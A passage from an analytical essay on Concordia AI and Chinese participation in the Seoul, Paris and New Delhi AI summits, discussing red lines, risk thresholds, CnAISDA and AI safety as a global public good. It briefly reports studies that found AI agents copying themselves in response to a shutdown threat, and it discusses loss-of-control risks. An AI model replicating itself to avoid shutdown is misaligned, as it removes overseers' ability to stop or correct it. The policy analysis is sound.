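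The Chinese text is much weaker on red lines. The firms promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but they did not say what would happen if a model crossed one, and they made no promise to stop. They prioritized testing large models in areas such as education, healthcare, finance and law, where the main worry is unreliable output rather than weapons or loss of control. Singer suggested that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI. The firms accepted the testing in Tse's proposal in general terms, but not the limits or the responses that crossing them would trigger.

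They may nevertheless have been under more pressure to keep their promises than the Seoul signatories. CAICT, which helped launch the commitments, belongs to China's industry ministry. Concordia AI reported that CAICT asked the firms to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and pointed them to the risk policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. Singer noted that an earlier pledge by the same alliance had helped form the basis of binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happened again, the government could compel developers, at least in China.

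### Red lines after Seoul

In September 2024, four months after Tse's speech, the scientists' dialogues addressed most of the missing questions at a meeting in Venice. The participants agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). They proposed early-warning thresholds below the Beijing red lines. A model below a threshold would need only limited testing, while the developer of a model above it would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. Governments could forbid further training or release until independent experts approved the safety case.

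The Venice participants wanted national authorities to enforce these rules, and an international body to make sure each country adopted a minimum set of them. They also called for research into ways for one state to check another's claims, such as audits or devices built into AI chips. They acknowledged that some of these methods did not exist yet.

The close resemblance to Tse's three pillars is poor evidence of his influence, because the Venice participants were building on their own Beijing statement, which Tse had quoted to the ministers. The idea of linking a developer's precautions to capability thresholds is older still. METR, an American evaluation group, dates the first company policy of this kind to September 2023. The idea was already spreading among researchers and companies, and Tse's contribution was to put it to governments.

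Governments have been slower. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urged them to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December 2026. The range of proposed red lines has also grown. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports expert discussions that produced seven areas for red lines, including children's safety, lethal autonomous weapons and human rights, without full agreement on the specific lines. A longer list attracts more supporters but gives each government more to object to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cited a UN scientific panel's view that the world urgently needed shared risk thresholds. Tse had made much the same request in Seoul.

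### Concordia AI's own framework

Concordia AI turned the idea into a procedure for developers in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which it issued with Shanghai AI Lab in 2025. The lab applied the framework in the study of 18 models. The framework sets red lines for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warning indicators, which together divide models into three zones. A developer can release a model in the green zone as usual and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer must suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

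To place a model, testers ask where it will operate, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. No model in the 2025 study crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but most crossed it for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. They continued the work in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which includes cases of AI agents that set up copies of themselves in response to the threat of a shutdown.

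*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already used "yellow line" to mean an early-warning threshold, in wording very similar to the Venice statement. So the framework drew on a wider discussion, but its structure is recognisably that of the Seoul speech: a limit, a warning before it, and a response to each. It is stricter than the speech because it includes suspension. The framework shows that Tse's organisation kept working on the proposal and found a major state-backed partner for it. But Shanghai AI Lab helped to write the thresholds and then judged the models against them, and other developers are free to ignore the result.

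The second version covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, among other dangers. Concordia AI and Z.AI adopted its red and yellow lines in their open-weight framework of November 2026, to which Tse contributed. He and his colleagues acknowledged there that many of the original procedures assume the developer can restrict access to the model, monitor its use or withdraw it, which the developer cannot do once the weights are public. They therefore want tests to trigger precautions earlier for open models.

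They did not extend this analysis to loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That reading of the evidence is defensible, but it omits a problem with autonomous replication. Even if open release does not make a model more likely to copy itself, it prevents the developer from suspending the model afterwards.

### Shared testing and emergencies

Concordia AI also built a small version of the early warning system that Tse had described. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares models from Chinese and American developers over time. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest risk score rose over one year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Scores for the GPT and Claude families stayed low, while those for DeepSeek and Qwen rose early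 and then fell. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The platform provides useful public information, and its chemical category matches Tse's request in Seoul. But Tse had also asked for a network of testers whose warnings would trigger a response. One organisation runs the platform, and no government has to act when a model crosses its threshold.

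In September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving superintelligent AI and hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). This was the nearest thing to a shared emergency protocol, though the two governments had been the furthest from agreeing on one. Neither agreed to slow AI development, and President Trump had written before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The channel would give Washington and Beijing a way to warn each other in the hypothetical case of the model that copies itself, but they would still have no agreed threshold for doing so and no obligation to restrain the developer.

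## Paris: joint events outside the official programme

In Paris, Concordia AI did most of its visible work at side events. Tse spoke on a panel at a safety conference on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, and Concordia AI co-hosted a seminar called "AI Safety as a Collective Challenge". On 11 February, a group of Chinese institutions held their own event to present CnAISDA. Concordia AI was not a founder of CnAISDA, but a speaker at the event cited Concordia AI's reports.

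### The panel and the seminar

Tse's panel was part of the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, held at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz among the speakers. ICT4Peace, an organisation that took part, reported sessions on global coordination, alignment and the control of AI systems, and linked to recordings. Its summary covers the keynote speakers but not Tse's panel. *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, a set of slides by Knott, a New Zealand computer scientist who was in Paris, also omits the panel, so Tse's argument is less well documented than his invitation.

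Concordia AI's partners for the seminar were the Carnegie Endowment, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and two centres at Tsinghua University. Concordia AI helped to choose the subject, whereas in Seoul Tse had been a guest at a meeting with a fixed agenda. There is little public evidence of what the participants said, but *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) is a substantial report on the same theme. Its 16 authors include Tse, Ng and researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, Carnegie, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

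Blomquist and colleagues published the report on 11 March, a month after the summit, so the seminar's audience may have seen an earlier version. They warned that not every author agreed with every point. The report is good evidence of what these Chinese and Western researchers were willing to publish together, but weaker evidence of Tse's own views.

### Safety as a global public good

Economists define a public good by two properties. One person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else, and nobody can shut others out. A stable climate has both properties. Ocean fish stocks are open to all, but a fish that one country catches is gone for the rest. Any number of people can read an academic journal, but the publisher can exclude those who don't pay.

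Blomquist and colleagues applied this definition to AI safety, by which they meant measures to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. The definition fits safe AI itself, because every country benefits if AI systems stay under human control, and none can keep the benefit to itself. But much of what produces safe AI is an ordinary private good. Two laboratories cannot use the same chips at once, and a company can patent a method or keep it secret. They therefore distinguished safe AI from the tools that help to provide it.

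The definition also explains why countries may spend too little on safety. Suppose a safety programme costs a country 3 units and gives that country and its rival 2 units of benefit each. If both countries run one, each receives 4 and pays 3, a gain of 1. If only one does, it loses 1 and its rival gains 2 without paying. Each country is better off not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and both miss the gain. Companies have the same problem, because they pay for all of their safety work but capture only part of the benefit. Rival states also fear that the other side will put its resources into offensive capabilities instead.

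The result changes if one country values safety enough. If its own benefit were 4, it would contribute the 3 even if its rival did nothing. Economists call a group containing such a country "privileged". According to the paper, great powers might provide some AI safety in this way, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. The Chinese regulations that Tse kept citing can be read this way, since foreigners could benefit from them even if China had adopted them purely for itself. But the paper also warned that powers acting separately may make the race between them worse.

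How many countries must take part depends on the problem. A common standard for assessing models needs broad participation, or developers will move to wherever the rules are lightest. Monitoring is only as effective as the weakest national system, because an unsafe model built in one country can harm all the others, just as a disease can spread from wherever surveillance is poorest. A technical breakthrough, such as a way to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended, needs only one successful laboratory and a way to share the result.

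Tse's proposal in Seoul for testers in every major centre of AI development rested on the idea that global safety depends on the least safe developer. If safety depended instead on a single research breakthrough, the case for an organisation that promotes cooperation would be much weaker, because Chinese and American laboratories could work separately and read each other's papers.

The paper describes several drawbacks of calling safety a global public good. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build frontier models may find it easier to avoid theirs. Companies may do less safety research if others expect them to give away the results. Poorer countries may suspect that safety requirements will slow their development, as many did about limits on carbon emissions. In the climate negotiations, governments responded to that suspicion with the principle of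 "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but not the same ones. A similar principle would suit AI, where a handful of countries create most of the risk.

The paper also left room for cooperation to begin without a treaty. It noted that nuclear, aviation and food safety rules all began at the national or local level, often after an accident, and became international later. That precedent is less reassuring for AI, because those industries could learn from accidents that stayed fairly local. The paper said it might be too late to correct mistakes once developers had deployed advanced systems.

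### What rivals could share

AI laboratories can easily share their plans for responding to incidents. Such a plan might cover whom staff should call if a model behaves dangerously, how to cut the model off from the internet and which records to keep. A rival could copy every step without learning anything about how to build a better model. Blomquist and colleagues list these plans among the safety work that developers can separate from capabilities, along with shutdown mechanisms, access controls and tools for detecting harmful content.

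Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, is a harder case. A technique that reveals the internal activity behind a deliberate falsehood would help people catch a deceptive model, but engineers could also use it to find and fix the cause of a model's failures at long calculations. A government that shared the technique with a rival might make the rival's models both safer and more powerful. The authors called this the "safety-capability paradox" and saw the same difficulty in research on alignment and reliability.

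They were inconsistent about where the boundary lies. They used interpretability as their example of safety work that can also enable riskier applications, but later named interpretability tools among the things developers could credibly separate from capabilities. Both may be true of different tools, but negotiators would need a way to tell the tools apart, and the report doesn't offer one. It does suggest that trusted intermediaries could pass on safety methods while withholding sensitive details, which would help only if both sides trusted the same intermediary.

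The boundary is also open to abuse. A company can describe an advance in capabilities as safety work, a practice known as "safety-washing", and the authors wanted measures that would expose it. Their other research priorities included:

- the minimum safety requirements that every country should guarantee
- ways to verify and share safety advances without giving away security secrets
- funding that would overcome the temptation to let others pay
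- a fair role for countries that use advanced AI but don't build it.

They also asked, rightly, how far the language of global public goods had ever led countries to act together. The report goes less far than the proposals Tse had put to ministers nine months earlier. It makes no specific policy recommendations, perhaps because 16 authors from such different institutions had to agree on the text.

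The phrase was already in use on both sides. A Chinese working report used it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, and the scientists who met in Venice adopted it that September. Two of the Chinese report's authors, Kai Jia and Jing Zhao, also worked on the joint report. The shared term was useful to an organisation trying to bring Chinese and Western institutions together, because neither side had to borrow it from the other.

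### CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes

Concordia AI listed eight founding members of CnAISDA. Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are academic institutions. The Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are state-backed laboratories. CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development are government-linked think tanks. Concordia AI is not one of the eight, though it is easy to mistake for a member because it had worked with several of them.

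The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University reported in *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) that more than 60 experts took part in the event on 11 February. The institute called it an "official side event", but it was separate from the negotiations. Its theme was progress in AI technology and its applications, and some of the Chinese speakers talked about farming, medicine and industry. Two foreign guests gave the plainest warnings about loss of control: Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, and Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

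Andrew Yao told the audience that Chinese safety research was booming and its teams were growing. Knott found him serious about studying and reducing the dangers. He noted in his slides, beside Yao's name, that China's "Concord AI Institute", evidently Concordia AI, publishes a yearly report. Concordia AI's own account doesn't mention the citation, so the slides are the only evidence for it. If Knott noted it correctly, Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, was using Concordia AI's work to tell foreigners about China, as Tse had set out to do with the first report at Bletchley.

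China chose a network over a single institute. Former vice minister Fu Ying explained why at another side event, according to Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), a Chinese-language summary of her remarks. She said that many ministries, institutions and companies in China were already working on safety, and that a network allowed all of them to take part. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) added in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers* that a network spared the government from having to choose one of them. The two explanations are compatible, although the second suggests that the government had not yet decided who should be in charge.

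The network's main job was to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models or take on other domestic duties, as the British and American institutes did. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended several of the side events, described it as a loose network, without a secretariat or executive body, that was unlikely to test models soon. CnAISDA had expertise, since its members included the three testing bodies Tse had cited in Seoul, but it had no visible authority to direct their testing or to make a company hand over a model.

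The network's official standing was also unclear. The organisers said they had the government's support, and Singer and colleagues found this credible but could not establish the exact relationship. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) called the network "semi-governmental". Concordia AI noted that no government representative had yet endorsed it in public, and Concordia AI too questioned its domestic mandate and its ability to test. Singer had written the public good report with Tse, so the assessments from Singer and colleagues and from Concordia AI are not fully independent, but they agree with the account in Geopolitechs.

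Singer and colleagues proposed the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China, based on how seriously Chinese leaders treated frontier safety and whether they made concrete commitments. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The session gave CnAISDA a prominent platform at home but did not necessarily give it a mandate. The conference also released a global action plan with detailed safety proposals, but it was unclear how anyone would carry them out.

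CnAISDA's members have since continued testing under their own names. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, conducted the 2025 and 2026 studies that applied the framework it had written with Concordia AI. This fits the original description of CnAISDA as a body that represents Chinese testers abroad and leaves the testing to them.

### Concordia AI's verdict on the summit

Concordia AI saw the seniority of China's envoy, Politburo member Zhang Guoqing, as one clear gain in Paris. Wu Zhaohui had been missing from the leaders' group photograph at Bletchley, but Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reported that Zhang posed with heads of state and government and other senior figures from more than 30 countries. Zhang offered in general terms to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share the achievements of AI. The Chinese experts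 at the side events were more specific about the dangers; Fu Ying, for instance, spoke of "future AI risks" in a time of "technological explosion".

Concordia AI judged that the summit "failed to achieve concrete safety protocols as seen at the Bletchley and Seoul summits". Others were harsher. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, accused it of "boosterism". Knott observed that the final statement did not even mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Speakers at a workshop on safety institutes called the summit a wasted opportunity.

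The criticism of Paris is fair, but the comparison overstates what Bletchley achieved. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding and set no thresholds, so it is hard to find a protocol in it, and China did not back the second day's agreement on testing. Seoul came closer to a protocol because companies promised to set risk thresholds, though Concordia AI itself called those promises "inherently limited by their voluntary nature". More accurately, governments in Paris dropped the warning of catastrophic harm they had agreed at Bletchley and added nothing to the work on thresholds begun in Seoul.

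Some progress on safety happened outside the official programme. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul commitments just before the summit, according to Geopolitechs, although the organisers only updated a list on their website, without an announcement. On 7 February the OECD launched a system for companies to report on how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. These steps were modest and voluntary, but at least as concrete as anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

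Awkwardly for Concordia AI, China stayed out of the most specific safety agreements at the first two summits, then sent its most senior envoy to Paris, where governments were asked to do the least on safety. The hosts' invitations partly explain this, but the same change of agenda may have led to both the more senior envoy and the weaker text.

There was a serious case for that change. Countries that build no frontier models have little to contribute to a discussion of when developers should stop, and more pressing reasons to care about who gets access to the technology. ORF Middle East's *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* contrasts the 28 states at Bletchley with more than 100 in Paris. Wider attendance did not guarantee results, even on development. In New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit*, one participant concluded that the summit had missed its chance to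 address the deep inequalities that AI contributes to.

Summits can address both safety and development without making them compete for the same two days. Cass-Beggs argued at the CnAISDA event that extreme risks depend mainly on the countries with the most advanced technology, while the United Nations could do more to spread the benefits. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* took up an Oxford proposal to split future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for the broader Paris agenda. Two tracks seem better than either alone, as long as countries outside the frontier track can see what its members decide, since they would share the consequences of a failure.

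### New Delhi and after

After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits. India still hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026, where AI adoption was again a prominent theme. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in its *Notes from the AI Governance Center* (2026) new announcements and funding but no moment likely to change the direction of AI policy.

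Concordia AI's clearest contribution that month was to the scientific work behind the summit series. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Ng as a contributor, as the interim version had done before Seoul. This does not show that Concordia AI had a role at the summit itself. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarised one session on coordinating AI safety between countries. Concordia AI had no listed speaker there, but one session is weak evidence about so large an event.

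The most important step between the United States and China in 2026 was the communication channel and regular dialogue that the White House announced in September, outside the summits. The two governments had begun to treat the gravest risks as a matter for direct talks, much as Cass-Beggs had suggested in Paris. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* places the next summit in Geneva in 2027, where other countries will next meet the two governments if both attend.
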